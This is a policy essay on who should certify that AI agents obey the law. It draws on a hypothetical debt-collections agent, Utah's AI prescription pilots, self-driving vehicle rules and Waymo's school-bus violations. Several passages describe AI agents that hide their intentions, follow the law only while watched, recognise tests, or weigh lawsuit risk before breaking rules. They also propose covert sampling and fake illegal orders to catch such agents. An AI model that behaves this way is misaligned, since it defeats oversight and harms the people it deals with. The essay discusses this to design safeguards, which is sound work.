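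Several of the agreement's terms would still suit a mandate. The company may use the permission only for the services in its proposal, and must obey every law that the agreement doesn't waive, including laws that change during the year. It can't use its terms of service to exclude liability for harm that the AI's output causes, and must show those terms to the state before starting. If a change in the law affects the agreement, the state can require an amendment, and the permission ends if the parties can't agree on one. The old terms continue in the meantime, which would be a mistake for the collections agent, because it could go on sending threats that the new law forbids.

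The pilots also show how an authority can exceed its legal powers. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that neither state nor federal law technically lets AI handle prescriptions, that Utah waived its own requirements, and that the FDA has signalled it won't intervene. Law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology, in an interview about the acne pilot, that a state can't waive federal law, and asked whether the system is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. Similarly, an authority in country A couldn't decide what country B's debt law allows.

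In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board sent a letter strongly recommending that the Doctronic pilot be suspended, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed it, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), sent the next day. The state later authorised further pilots, including Nolla's. An office whose job is to encourage new AI services will probably judge their risks more leniently than a board whose job is to protect patients. A legality mandate should specify which kind of authority decides and require it to answer the other's objections in public.

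Approval in stages is less useful against an agent that hides its intentions. If such an agent knows that lawyers are reading every message, it will follow the law until they stop. The authority can make this strategy harder by reading a random sample of messages throughout the agent's use and never letting the agent see which ones are chosen. Some of these agents would then be caught in the third stage, after they had harmed real debtors. That risk is acceptable only if the harm is limited and the authority can stop the agent quickly.

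A pilot of a government agent may not include any illegal orders. A military agent, for example, could complete three years of ordinary work without showing what it would do if a president told it to kill a rival. The authority could send the agent fake illegal orders during normal service, through the usual channels and without warning, while making sure that obeying them has no real effect. The agent might still learn to recognise the fake orders, and the few officials who know about the exercise would have to keep it secret from the commanders whose orders they are imitating.

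## Self-driving vehicles, where obeying the law is already certified

Self-driving cars must obey the same traffic rules as human drivers, and several governments want confirmation that the cars can do so before they carry passengers without a driver. In Britain, a government minister will decide. The EU and Germany use vehicle approval authorities, and the United States relies mostly on the manufacturer. The AI Act's conformity assessment does not cover cars because the EU regulates them under separate vehicle laws.

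### Britain's "acceptably low risk" test

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives the UK Secretary of State for Transport the power to authorise vehicles that can drive themselves "safely and legally". A vehicle travels legally "if it travels with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction", but the Act sets no figure for that risk. The minister judges each vehicle for particular places and conditions, which the authorisation must list, so a car might qualify for motorways in daylight but not for city centres.

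The minister must consult a statement of safety principles when deciding whether a vehicle is safe, but the Act provides no such guidance on whether it obeys the law. The draft principles partly fill this gap. The Department for Transport's public consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes ten principles, the first of which is that vehicles "should use the road in accordance with traffic laws and the Highway Code".

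The department decided against a numerical safety target because Britain's pilots are too small to prove that a vehicle meets one, some police forces' collision records are unreliable, and collision figures arrive too late for a decision made before deployment. The department would instead have assessors look at how a vehicle behaves. The agency that runs British driving tests has already worked with the vehicle certification agency to adapt its examiners' framework to self-driving vehicles.

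An infraction is anything the vehicle does that would be an offence, or lead to a penalty charge, if a person were controlling it. The Act adds that "nothing can be proved about the mental state" of this imaginary person. On a natural reading, this excludes offences that require proof of knowledge or intention. The exclusion matters little on the road, because speeding and careless driving need no such proof. For the collections agent, the same clause would exclude fraud and knowingly false threats, which are among the worst things it could do. O'Keefe and colleagues instead suggest keeping the offence and removing its mental element.

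After a single infraction, the minister can restrict, suspend or withdraw the authorisation without the company's consent, or order changes, compensation or a financial penalty. The minister can also suspend the authorisation on suspicion while investigating. The entry test accepts that some violations will happen, but a company can't excuse a particular violation by pointing to its low average violation rate. A legality mandate could copy this combination.

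The Act is also much stricter than the AI Act about false statements. A company that gives the minister false or misleading safety information commits a crime, and so does the individual it has nominated as responsible for that information, unless they took all reasonable precautions. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 if the true information would have revealed a heightened risk of a dangerous incident and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. These offences cover safety information, so a legality mandate would need to extend them to information about legal compliance.

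No company has yet gone through this procedure. The relevant part of the Act was not in force in June 2026, and the minister can't authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved the safety principles, so nobody knows yet how low a risk the minister will accept. The consultation on the principles ran until 9 September, according to Future Transport News' *UK launches consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles*. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date for the full framework.

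### The EU, Germany and the United States

EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which has applied since 2022, sets the rules for type-approval of fully automated vehicles. Under type-approval, an authority approves a design and the manufacturer builds vehicles to match. The regulation's original text covered only small production series. The driving system must comply with the traffic rules of the country where it operates. A national approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety management, examines its safety case and simulations, and has the vehicle tested on tracks and roads. Type-approval from one member state is generally valid in all of them, but traffic rules are national, so an authority may have to judge behaviour under another country's law. A notified body would face the same difficulty with debt law.

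Germany has had its own law on self-driving vehicles since 2021. The Federal Motor Transport Authority grants an operating permit for the vehicle, and an authority in the relevant state approves the area where it may drive. The vehicle must be able, without human help, to follow the traffic rules addressed to drivers. If it could continue only by breaking a rule, for instance by crossing a solid line to pass a parked lorry, it must stop safely and propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who decides whether to allow it. A collections agent should treat a doubtful message in a similar way.

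US manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal authority approves the vehicles first. These standards mostly concern equipment such as brakes and lights. States set the traffic rules, and no federal standard tests whether driving software obeys them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects after deployment and order a recall.

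California requires a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles before a company can offer driverless rides to the public. To get one, the manufacturer must certify that the vehicle is designed to comply with traffic law, except where a breach would make people safer. The permit therefore rests largely on the manufacturer's own statement about legality. In October 2023, the department suspended the permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian. One ground was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Since July 2026, California police have also been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

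| Regime and status in late 2026 | Duty | Assessor | Evidence | After approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, not yet in operation | "Acceptably low risk" of a traffic infraction | Secretary of State for Transport | Type-approval, simulation, track and road tests | Yearly report on all authorised vehicles, sanctions for any infraction |
| EU, in force | Comply with the traffic rules of the country of operation | National approval authority | Audit, safety case, simulation, track and road tests | Manufacturer reports safety-relevant events |
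| Germany, in force | Follow the rules addressed to drivers, or stop and ask a human | Federal authority for the vehicle, state authority for the area | Manufacturer's documentation and binding declaration | Human supervisor, stored driving data |
| US federal law, in force | Meet equipment standards, with no test of obedience to traffic law | Manufacturer | Manufacturer's own tests | Crash reports, defect investigations, recalls |
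| California, in force | Design the vehicle to comply with traffic law, with an exception for safety | Manufacturer, with a permit from the state | Manufacturer's certification and test records | Police notices, suspension of the permit |

### How Waymo's cars came to pass stopped school buses

The best evidence on how well self-driving vehicles obey the law in use comes from Waymo, an Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several US cities. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and wait until it has finished loading. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so in Austin, Texas, and Atlanta, Georgia. At the time, neither state required an official to examine the software before Waymo used it.

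Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included features to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on while children were still getting on or off.

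The older features had not caused this behaviour before the update. An assessor who had approved the previous version might easily have accepted the new one as a routine improvement in prediction. A test that only checked whether the car stopped for a bus would also have missed the fault, because the car often stopped.

Waymo linked 12 citations to its cars passing stopped school buses, all between 25 September and 14 November. Its cars were then driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). That is roughly one citation per 1.5 million miles from mid-September to mid-November. A tester would need about 4.5 million miles without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the rate was lower than that. A few thousand simulated encounters with loading school buses would have been a much cheaper test.

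### Who found the fault

Waymo's own monitoring identified the first known event, on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove past its extended stop arm. In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that such events were becoming more frequent and traced the cause. On 30 October, a company committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule, and every affected car had it by 17 November.

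NHTSA learned about the problem separately, from a media report. On 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta had driven around the front of a stopped bus, close to children getting off. The agency opened its investigation on 17 October. It already required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, but that requirement didn't cover passing a bus without hitting anyone.

The Atlanta case prompted the Austin school district to check footage from its own bus cameras. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, none of the district's bus drivers had reported a Waymo car. The district dated its earliest cases to the first week of classes in August, about a month before the first event in Waymo's filing. The recalled software may therefore not have been the only cause.

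The manufacturer's checks before release missed the fault. Waymo then caught it through monitoring, while the authorities learned of it from the Austin cameras and a video from Atlanta. This is some evidence for self-assessment, since Waymo had the data and found the cause within weeks. But the public would have known far less without records that Waymo didn't control.

On 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it believed its approach complied with each applicable school-bus law, and on what basis (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). The agency also asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. That count is the right denominator for calculating the violation rate, and only Waymo could supply it. Failing to answer could cost the company up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million.

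### The recall and what followed in 2026

On 10 December 2025, Waymo filed a formal recall of the software in 3,067 vehicles, more than three weeks after it had finished installing the correction. Waymo owned all the vehicles, so no customers had to bring one in.

The district had asked Waymo to stop driving for four hours each morning and afternoon, when school buses were busiest. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked the company whether it would comply, but Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and kept driving during those hours. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. Under the British Act, a minister who suspected an infraction could have excluded those hours from the authorisation during an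 inquiry.

The violations continued after the recall. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reported that the Austin count had reached 24 by mid-January. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes, opened its own inquiry that month.

One of the January cases had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus on 12 January and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven cars also passed the bus. These findings are preliminary.

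The NTSB later added an incident from 25 March to its inquiry (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*). In November 2026, NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether Waymo's software fix was adequate. Reuters reported that most of the incidents came after Waymo had finished installing the fix (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026).

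Most incidents came after the correction, but this doesn't show that the correction failed. The affected software was in wide use for only about two months beforehand, and the period afterwards was much longer, so it could contain most of the incidents even if the cars had become safer. NHTSA also keeps its total confidential. In Austin, the district had counted 20 of its 24 violations by December, so the agency probably has many later reports that the public can't see. Outsiders can't calculate a rate without the total and the number of encounters with buses.

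A comparison with human drivers needs the same figures. School Bus Fleet notes that the Austin district reported thousands of stop-arm violations that school year, the vast majority by human drivers. If the total was 3,000, Waymo's 24 violations would be 0.8% of it, and its cars would be worse than average only if they made up less than 0.8% of the vehicles that encountered stopped buses. But a faulty software release affects every car that runs it, whereas a careless human driver affects only one, so a regulator has good reason to act quickly even if the cars' average violation rate is respectable.

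### What carries over to the collections agent

Compliance with traffic law is easier to certify than compliance with debt law, partly because traffic law is a single code and most of it depends on things a camera can record. But some of its terms are open to interpretation. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", which is as hard to define as undue pressure on a debtor. Such questions arise in a minority of driving situations, so a certificate that left them out would still cover most of what a car does, whereas a collections agent's certificate would omit much of what debtors need protection from.

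Illegal messages are also harder to count than illegal driving. The Austin buses carried cameras that recorded every vehicle, and a bystander can film a robotaxi. A debtor sees only her own messages and may not know which of them break the law. The British Act offers a partial solution. It lets the government require police and local authorities to report relevant incidents involving self-driving vehicles, and a legality mandate could place a similar duty on courts and consumer authorities. Otherwise, the supervising authority would depend on the provider's monitoring and have no independent record, like the bus footage, to check it against.

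Miles are of limited use as a denominator. NHTSA asked about encounters with stopped school buses because most miles include none, and most of the collections agent's contacts are likewise harmless reminders. The agent's opportunities to break the law are harder to recognise than a stopped bus, because a person has to read the file and the message to identify them. The statute would have to list the facts that make a contact count as an opportunity, such as a debt past the time limit for suing or a mention of illness.

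The January incident in Austin shows the risk of relying on human review. The software put the right question to a human, who answered it incorrectly. The collections agent in earlier examples also relies on human review, since it holds doubtful messages for a lawyer, and Germany has a similar rule for cars. An assessor should therefore test the reviewers as well as the agent, for example by sending them cases with known answers and measuring how often they release an illegal message.

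The law must also decide who is responsible for a reviewer's mistake. In Austin, Waymo both made the driving system and operated the cars. The British Act separates these roles. It makes one company responsible for the vehicle's ability to drive legally, and allows the government to license another, the operator, to handle problems during journeys without a driver. If an infraction is wholly due to the operator's breach of its duties, the minister can't penalise the first company for it. A legality mandate could divide responsibility in the same way between the provider, which designed the agent, and the lender whose employee released the message.

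If a fault appears after approval, Britain's minister can shorten the list of authorised places and conditions. In another 2026 recall, over software that could let cars enter closed freeway construction zones, NHTSA reported that Waymo had restricted freeway driving while it developed a remedy. Similarly, if the collections agent began to threaten people over expired debts, its provider could stop it from contacting anyone about old debts while looking for the cause.

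Vehicle regulators have also had to deal with software that detects tests. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars whose software reduced pollution only during official emissions tests. The cars passed for years, until researchers measured their exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers had written the software deliberately, so investigators could eventually find it in the code. If an AI agent learned during training to recognise tests, there would be no such code for investigators to find.

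The largest difference is that an AI agent's users can tell it to break the law. A lender can tell its collections agent to threaten people, and the agent's provider may have trained it to be helpful to lenders. A Waymo passenger can choose a destination but can't tell the car to pass a stopped school bus, so vehicle assessors mainly need to find out whether the system can follow the law. None of the five regimes requires an assessor to order a car to break the law and see whether it refuses, so the drafters of a legality mandate for AI agents would have to add that test.

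## Choosing a route for a given agent and duty

A drafter who has worded a duty to follow the law must still decide who should check each kind of agent against it. Five questions, taken in order, settle most cases:

1. Can an assessor tell whether the agent broke the rule?
2. How much harm would a violation do, and could anyone undo it?
3. Would victims notice the violation, sue and get paid?
4. Is there an outside assessor who finds failures that the provider misses?
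5. Is the deployer the state?

The drafter should first check how specific the duty is, because no route can certify compliance with a rule if nobody can recognise a breach. If two lawyers disagree about half of the test messages, a stricter reviewer gives the verdict more authority without knowing any better which messages break the rule. The drafter should then turn that part of the duty into a list of measures the provider must take, or require the agent to hold doubtful cases for a human.

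A wrong certificate matters more when the harm the agent could cause is more severe. A shop can refund a mistaken order. A lender can repay money it wasn't owed but can't undo the weeks of fear it caused, and nobody can undo a search of someone's home. If the harm is grave and irreversible and no assessor can reliably find the fault, a stricter certificate won't help, and the agent should instead be denied the means to do the act, such as access to phone records it could misuse.

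### When lawsuits afterwards are enough

The question about victims comes from the economics of accidents. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared making people pay for harm after they cause it with setting safety rules that apply whether or not harm occurs. Four conditions determine which works better:

- **Knowledge.** Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which is sensible if the company understands the risk better than the authority does.
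- **Ability to pay.** A company that can't pay for the full harm has too little reason to prevent it.
- **Chance of escaping a lawsuit.** The same is true of a company that victims are unlikely to sue.
- **Administrative costs.** Regulation costs money for every company, while liability mostly costs money when somebody is harmed.

Knowledge and administrative costs usually favour liability, and the other two conditions favour regulation. Shavell concluded that practice broadly fits this analysis, since ordinary accidents are left mainly to liability and serious health and environmental hazards are regulated directly.

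The lender has a high chance of escaping a lawsuit over its collections agent's illegal threats. Suppose a threat makes someone pay €900 that she doesn't owe, and one such victim in 50 sues and gets the money back. The lender then repays an average of €18 for every €900 it collects illegally. The provider probably knows its agent best, but a consumer authority that reads thousands of complaints may know more about how the messages affect debtors.

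### The cost of each route

If lawsuits won't do the job, a drafter can compare the routes by their expected cost to society:

Expected cost = K + D·b + q·m·H + (1 − q)·f·V

K is the cost of the review. D is the delay in months, and b is the benefit lost per month. q is the chance that the agent fails the duty, m is the share of failing agents that pass the review, and H is the harm a failing agent does before somebody stops it. f is the share of good agents that the assessor refuses, and V is the value lost with each such refusal.

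The numbers below are invented. In this example, one agent in ten fails the duty (q = 0.1), a month of delay costs €0.2 million, and refusing a good agent costs €5 million.

| Route | K | D | m | f | Expected cost | If H is €10m | If H is €100m | If H is €300m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | €0.05m | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | €0.05m + 0.08H | €0.85m | €8.05m | €24.05m |
| Notified body | €0.3m | 6 | 0.4 | 0.05 | €1.725m + 0.04H | €2.13m | €5.73m | €13.73m |
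| Public authority | €0.6m | 12 | 0.3 | 0.1 | €3.45m + 0.03H | €3.75m | €6.45m | €12.45m |

Compared with self-assessment, the notified body costs €1.675 million more in fees, delay and wrongful refusals. It halves the share of failing agents that get through, which saves 4% of H, so it becomes the cheaper route once H exceeds about €42 million. The authority costs another €1.725 million and saves only a further 1% of H, so it is cheaper than the notified body only when H exceeds about €173 million.

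A stricter route is worth paying for only if its reviewer detects more failures. Suppose the notified body is barely better at finding failures than the provider, and misses 75% of them instead of 40%. Its fees and delays are the same, but it now saves only 0.5% of H, so the value of H above which it is cheaper than self-assessment rises from €42 million to €335 million. It would never be the cheapest of the three routes, because the authority is cheaper than self-assessment once H exceeds €68 million.

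The threshold also depends heavily on delay. If the notified body with the original miss rate took two months instead of six, it would be better than self-assessment above about €22 million. A higher failure rate has a similar effect. If 30% of agents failed the duty, the threshold would be about €14 million. The size of the business matters much less. When an agent's use grows tenfold, the harm from a bad agent, the cost of each month's delay and the loss from a wrongful refusal all grow tenfold, while only the reviewer's fee stays the same.

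The formula leaves out how assessment changes behaviour. A provider that expects a demanding review may build a better agent, just as the plants in Gujarat polluted less once their auditors reported honestly. If this halved the share of failing agents sent for review, the notified body's threshold would fall to about €28 million. A certificate can also make a lender careless, which would raise H. The formula also gives equal weight to a euro lost by a debtor and a euro gained by a lender, and a legislature may well reject that.

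The bigger problem is that nobody knows m for a duty to follow the law. A legislature could have it measured before relying on any route. Engineers would plant one known fault in each of 20 agents and give the agents to providers' test teams and candidate notified bodies, without telling either what to look for. If the providers' teams found four faults and a notified body found 12, their estimated miss rates would be 0.8 and 0.4, as in the table. But with only 20 agents, the notified body's true miss rate could plausibly lie between about 0.2 and 0.64. Planted faults are also likely to be easier to find than a disposition that the agent conceals during tests, so the trial would probably underestimate both miss rates.

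### When the deployer is the state

The answer to the question about lawsuits is different when a state deploys the agent. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate this with a prisoner in a US state who will lose part of his eyesight unless he takes a medicine every day. To punish him for a disrespectful remark, the warden forges a doctor's note and the pharmacist withholds the medicine. The prisoner can't sue the state, which is immune, but he can sue the warden for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will probably cover the damages.

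If an AI agent replaces the official who runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner has no one to sue, even though the law on medical care in prisons hasn't changed. The agent can't be held liable because it isn't a legal person. The state has nothing to cover because nobody is personally liable, and the medical staff acted on a document they believed.

This example depends on American immunity rules, and many European states accept more liability for their officials' acts. But even where a victim can sue, taxpayers pay the damages, so the official who gave the order may not care. A prior check is therefore worth more for state deployers, and the assessor must be someone the deployer can't overrule.

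### A shopping agent

An agent that buys clothes, groceries and concert tickets for consumers within a budget might claim a student discount for someone who isn't a student, or open false accounts to get round a limit on tickets per buyer. An assessor can recognise most such violations from the agent's records.

The harm is mostly financial. Suppose a failing agent commits 50,000 violations before its provider corrects it, and each causes €20 of harm, so H is €1 million. Online shops keep records and have a reason to complain, and payment companies can often reverse a purchase. If the provider can pay, liability should work fairly well.

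Without any assessment, every failing agent reaches the market (m = 1) and the other costs in the formula disappear, which leaves 0.1H. Self-assessment costs less than that only when H exceeds €2.5 million. When H is €1 million, no assessment costs €100,000 and self-assessment costs €130,000, so the shopping agent shouldn't need a certificate. The provider should still block a few dangerous purchases, such as prescription medicines for someone without a prescription.

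Liability here should fall mainly on the provider, because a user who asked for the cheapest tickets may not know that the agent opened false accounts. In their report on the Cambridge workshop, O'Keefe and colleagues say it would be unjust to hold the user fully responsible when an AI system uses criminal means to carry out an innocuous request.

### The collections agent

The collections agent is a mixed case. Only part of its duty is specific enough to test. Its victims can recover money, but this does not undo their distress, and few of them will sue.

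Existing categories don't help much in choosing a route. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples on its AI Act help site, excludes systems that only monitor a lender's credit exposure after the loan, and doesn't mention debt collection. A debt-collection agent could become high-risk if a public authority used it, because the Act covers systems that help decide whether an authority should reclaim a benefit. Even then, Article 43 would leave the assessment to the provider.

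Suppose a failing collections agent puts illegal pressure on 1,000 people a year, and each loses €3,000, counting money, advice and distress. If nobody stops it for four years, H is €12 million, far below the €42 million at which a notified body becomes worthwhile. An intermediate route between self-declaration and a notified body is for a laboratory to test the agent and the provider to sign the declaration, as with American toys. Assume, again with invented numbers, that the laboratory costs €0.15 million in total, takes half a month, passes half of failing agents and wrongly fails 2% of good ones.

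| Route | If H is €12m | If debtors' losses count three times |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | €1.01m | €2.93m |
| Laboratory tests, provider's signature | €0.94m | €2.14m |
| Notified body | €2.21m | €3.17m |

At €12 million, the laboratory's advantage over plain self-assessment is too small to be meaningful. The advantage becomes clear once the legislature gives extra weight to people who can't choose the agent and have little money. The notified body is not the best route with or without that weighting, and would need to review much faster or detect much more to become so.

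### A police agent

A police force in country A uses an agent that reads case files, requests phone records and drafts applications for search warrants. Some of its duties are quite specific. It must not request phone records without a court order where the law requires one, and it must not leave out evidence that favours the suspect. An assessor can easily test the rule on court orders, but needs an experienced criminal lawyer to test the rule on evidence.

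Violations are serious and mostly go unnoticed, so lawsuits will deter very little. A person who has spent a month in custody can't get that month back, and someone whose phone records the police obtained illegally will rarely find out.

The AI Act might not require an assessment. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement*, another page of examples, does not class systems as high-risk if they manage cases, schedule patrols or find patterns across investigations, such as similar break-in methods. Software that gathers convictions and probation reports into a file for human officers is also exempt because the work is preparatory. An agent that manages cases and requests phone records could therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, even though it has many opportunities to break surveillance law. Some borderline classifications may still change. The Commission published draft guidelines on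 classification on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026).

The cost formula is least useful for this agent. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that a minister will order the agent, at some point in its service, to spy on an opposition party before an election. For this risk alone to justify choosing an authority instead of a notified body, the damage would have to exceed about €17 billion. Parliaments don't put a price on such damage, and any figure would reflect a conclusion already reached.

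The answers to the other questions are a better reason to require approval by a public authority. There will be little chance to correct mistakes later, and a notified body that the supplier chose and paid would have poor incentives. But the authority's independence matters a great deal. If the interior minister controls it and it misses 75% of failures as a result, the threshold above which it beats self-assessment rises from €68 million to €680 million. It would then add a year's delay and official approval but hardly any protection.

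Approval should not be the only control on some of the agent's powers. The phone company's system could refuse any request without a valid court order number, which would stop illegal requests from both the agent and human officers. And if the authority can't find a test that would reveal whether the agent omits evidence, a human should write the warrant applications. Withholding that one power avoids most of the drawbacks of banning AI agents from government altogether. O'Keefe and his co-authors are sceptical of such a ban because citizens would miss out on better services and the state may need AI to supervise other AI.

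### Different routes for different parts of one duty

An agent can use several routes at once. For the collections agent, the provider could assess its own procedures for keeping up with changes in the law, and a laboratory could test how the agent handles calling hours and expired debts. A notified body could assess only grave acts, such as impersonating a bailiff, and the consumer authority could answer questions about undue pressure.

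Article 43 of the AI Act lets the Commission move a high-risk use from self-assessment to all or part of the notified-body review procedure. For example, the Commission could require an outside check of the test reports but let the provider assess its own quality management system.

Splitting the duty can also reduce delay. Suppose that recent debts bring 80% of the agent's benefit and old debts cause nearly all the illegal threats. The provider could start with recent debts immediately while a notified body reviews how the agent handles old ones. A six-month delay would then cost €0.24 million instead of €1.2 million, and the notified body's review would become worthwhile at about €18 million of harm.

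The laboratory may find each call lawful and the consumer authority may accept each message, even if the calls and messages together amount to harassment. One party therefore has to be responsible for the whole. The provider is the natural choice. It would issue a single declaration naming who checked which part, and run a final test of complete cases from first reminder to last.

### Regulatory sandboxes

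In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops and tests a system for a limited time under an authority's supervision, following a plan the two have agreed on. The European Union's amending regulation requires every member state, alone or with others, to have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027. The AI Office may open one for the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller companies.

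Participation is voluntary and isn't limited to high-risk systems, so the collections agent could apply. If another authority supervises some aspects of a system, it must be involved in supervising those aspects of the test. This is the most useful feature for an open-ended duty, because an official who knows debt law could read the agent's doubtful messages and explain which ones break it. Those explanations would supply the outside benchmark that notified bodies lack.

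At the end, the provider can get an exit report on the results. *Art. 57 AI Act* (ai-act-law.eu) requires notified bodies and market surveillance authorities to take these reports "positively into account" and speed up the assessment to a reasonable extent. A report on debt law would help other providers too, but it can be published only if both the provider and the authority agree. A legality mandate should require the authority to publish at least its interpretation of the law.

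Providers may not find a sandbox attractive. Ahern (2025) points out that it gives no presumption of conformity and can't relax legal rules, and that companies may worry about confidentiality. A company that can use a harmonised standard may prefer that route. For a legality mandate, though, keeping the rules in force is an advantage. Utah suspended some of its rules to run the prescription pilots, whereas a collections agent in an EU sandbox would have to obey debt law from the first message. Its provider would remain liable to debtors the agent harmed, but would not be fined under the AI Act if it followed the sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith.

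The usefulness of a sandbox also depends heavily on its design. The European Parliament Think Tank's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) summarises work by Novelli and colleagues, who distinguish between the rules for entry, the realism of the tests and the route out. A sandbox that admits only cooperative lenders would never show what the agent does when a lender asks for something illegal. Ahern also wants the Commission to coordinate national sandboxes. Without coordination, a provider could look for the country with the easiest one.

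The same technical equipment could serve every route. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) proposes technical sandboxes, which are test environments that support self-assessment, regulatory sandboxes and notified-body reviews. They would also give regulators data to learn from. If a provider and a notified body tested the agent on the same simulated debtors, an authority could compare their results. The operator would have to keep some cases back for outside reviewers.

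### Disclosure in place of approval

A legislature could instead let providers sell any agent, as long as they publish how often it breaks the law in standard tests. This costs little and doesn't delay sales. It works if the people who read the results can act on them and want the agent to obey the law. For example, a consumer can stop using a shopping agent that keeps getting her accounts blocked.

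Lenders, not debtors, choose the collections agent, and a lender that wants an agent willing to break the law might use the table to find the ones with the worst records. Disclosure therefore needs a second rule that gives lenders a reason to choose a compliant agent, such as liability for choosing one with a poor record.

O'Keefe and colleagues also mention nullification rules, which deny legal effect to what a lawless agent does. If the agent obtained a payment plan by an illegal threat, the plan would be void and the lender would have to return the money. This gives lenders a reason to choose an agent carefully even if nobody has to approve the agent, but it works only if someone notices the threat.

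Other duties would make lawsuits easier. The law could require the agent to give debtors a copy of every message and the name of its provider, keep its logs, and carry insurance. If this raised the share of victims who sue and win from one in 50 to one in five, the average repayment on an illegal €900 would rise from €18 to €180. Damages of five times the loss would then remove the profit from breaking the law.

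### The case for liability alone

Some critics would stop there and drop certification. Their best argument is about the open-ended terms that every assessor struggles with. Nobody has to define "undue pressure" in advance if a court can look at what the agent wrote to a particular woman and what the lender knew about her illness. The law doesn't change, and providers have to predict how courts will apply it, as human debt collectors do.

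Shavell, in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, shows that a negligence rule also costs less to enforce than regulation because courts examine behaviour only after harm, and that this lets them examine it in more detail. For example, an assessor might pay lawyers to read 3,000 simulated messages, nearly all of them harmless, whereas a court would closely read only 20 real cases if 20 debtors sued.

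If few victims sue, the critics can propose higher damages. If one in 50 victims sues successfully, damages of 50 times the loss, or €45,000 for a €900 loss, would in theory restore the full deterrent. EU law also helps people with small claims sue together. Since 27 July 2026, approved consumer organisations have been able to sue on behalf of groups under the AI Act, so a legality mandate in the Act could be enforced through collective lawsuits.

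Large damages multiples can exceed what the provider is able to pay. If 1,000 people a year lose €900 each and the first claims arrive after four years, 80 successful claimants would together be owed €3.6 million. A small provider may have spent the money or closed by then. Compulsory insurance would cover the claims, but it improves the agent only if the insurer can tell good agents from bad ones. This is the same problem the assessor faces, except that the insurer pays to solve it. Collective lawsuits work best once somebody has noticed a pattern, which is hard when each debtor sees only her own messages.

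Courts also make mistakes that can hurt good providers. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that unpredictable judgments discourage companies from useful activity. Safety standards set in advance can reduce that risk if compliance limits or removes liability. A careful provider might therefore want an assessment if passing it created a presumption of reasonable care.

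The most serious objection to relying on liability alone is that an AI henchman already weighs the chance of a lawsuit. Higher damages would make it obey more often, but it would still make that calculation, and the remaining violations would be those victims were least able to discover. A prior assessment addresses this only if it can distinguish a henchman from a law-following agent, and none of the routes can yet do so reliably.

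For most private agents, regulation and liability should be used together. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell finds that neither is necessarily better, because regulators lack information about each company's risk and companies may escape lawsuits or be unable to pay. Using both is generally an improvement. For the collections agent, a modest test before sale would remove providers that lawsuits wouldn't deter, and liability would give the others a reason to prevent harms that the test didn't cover.
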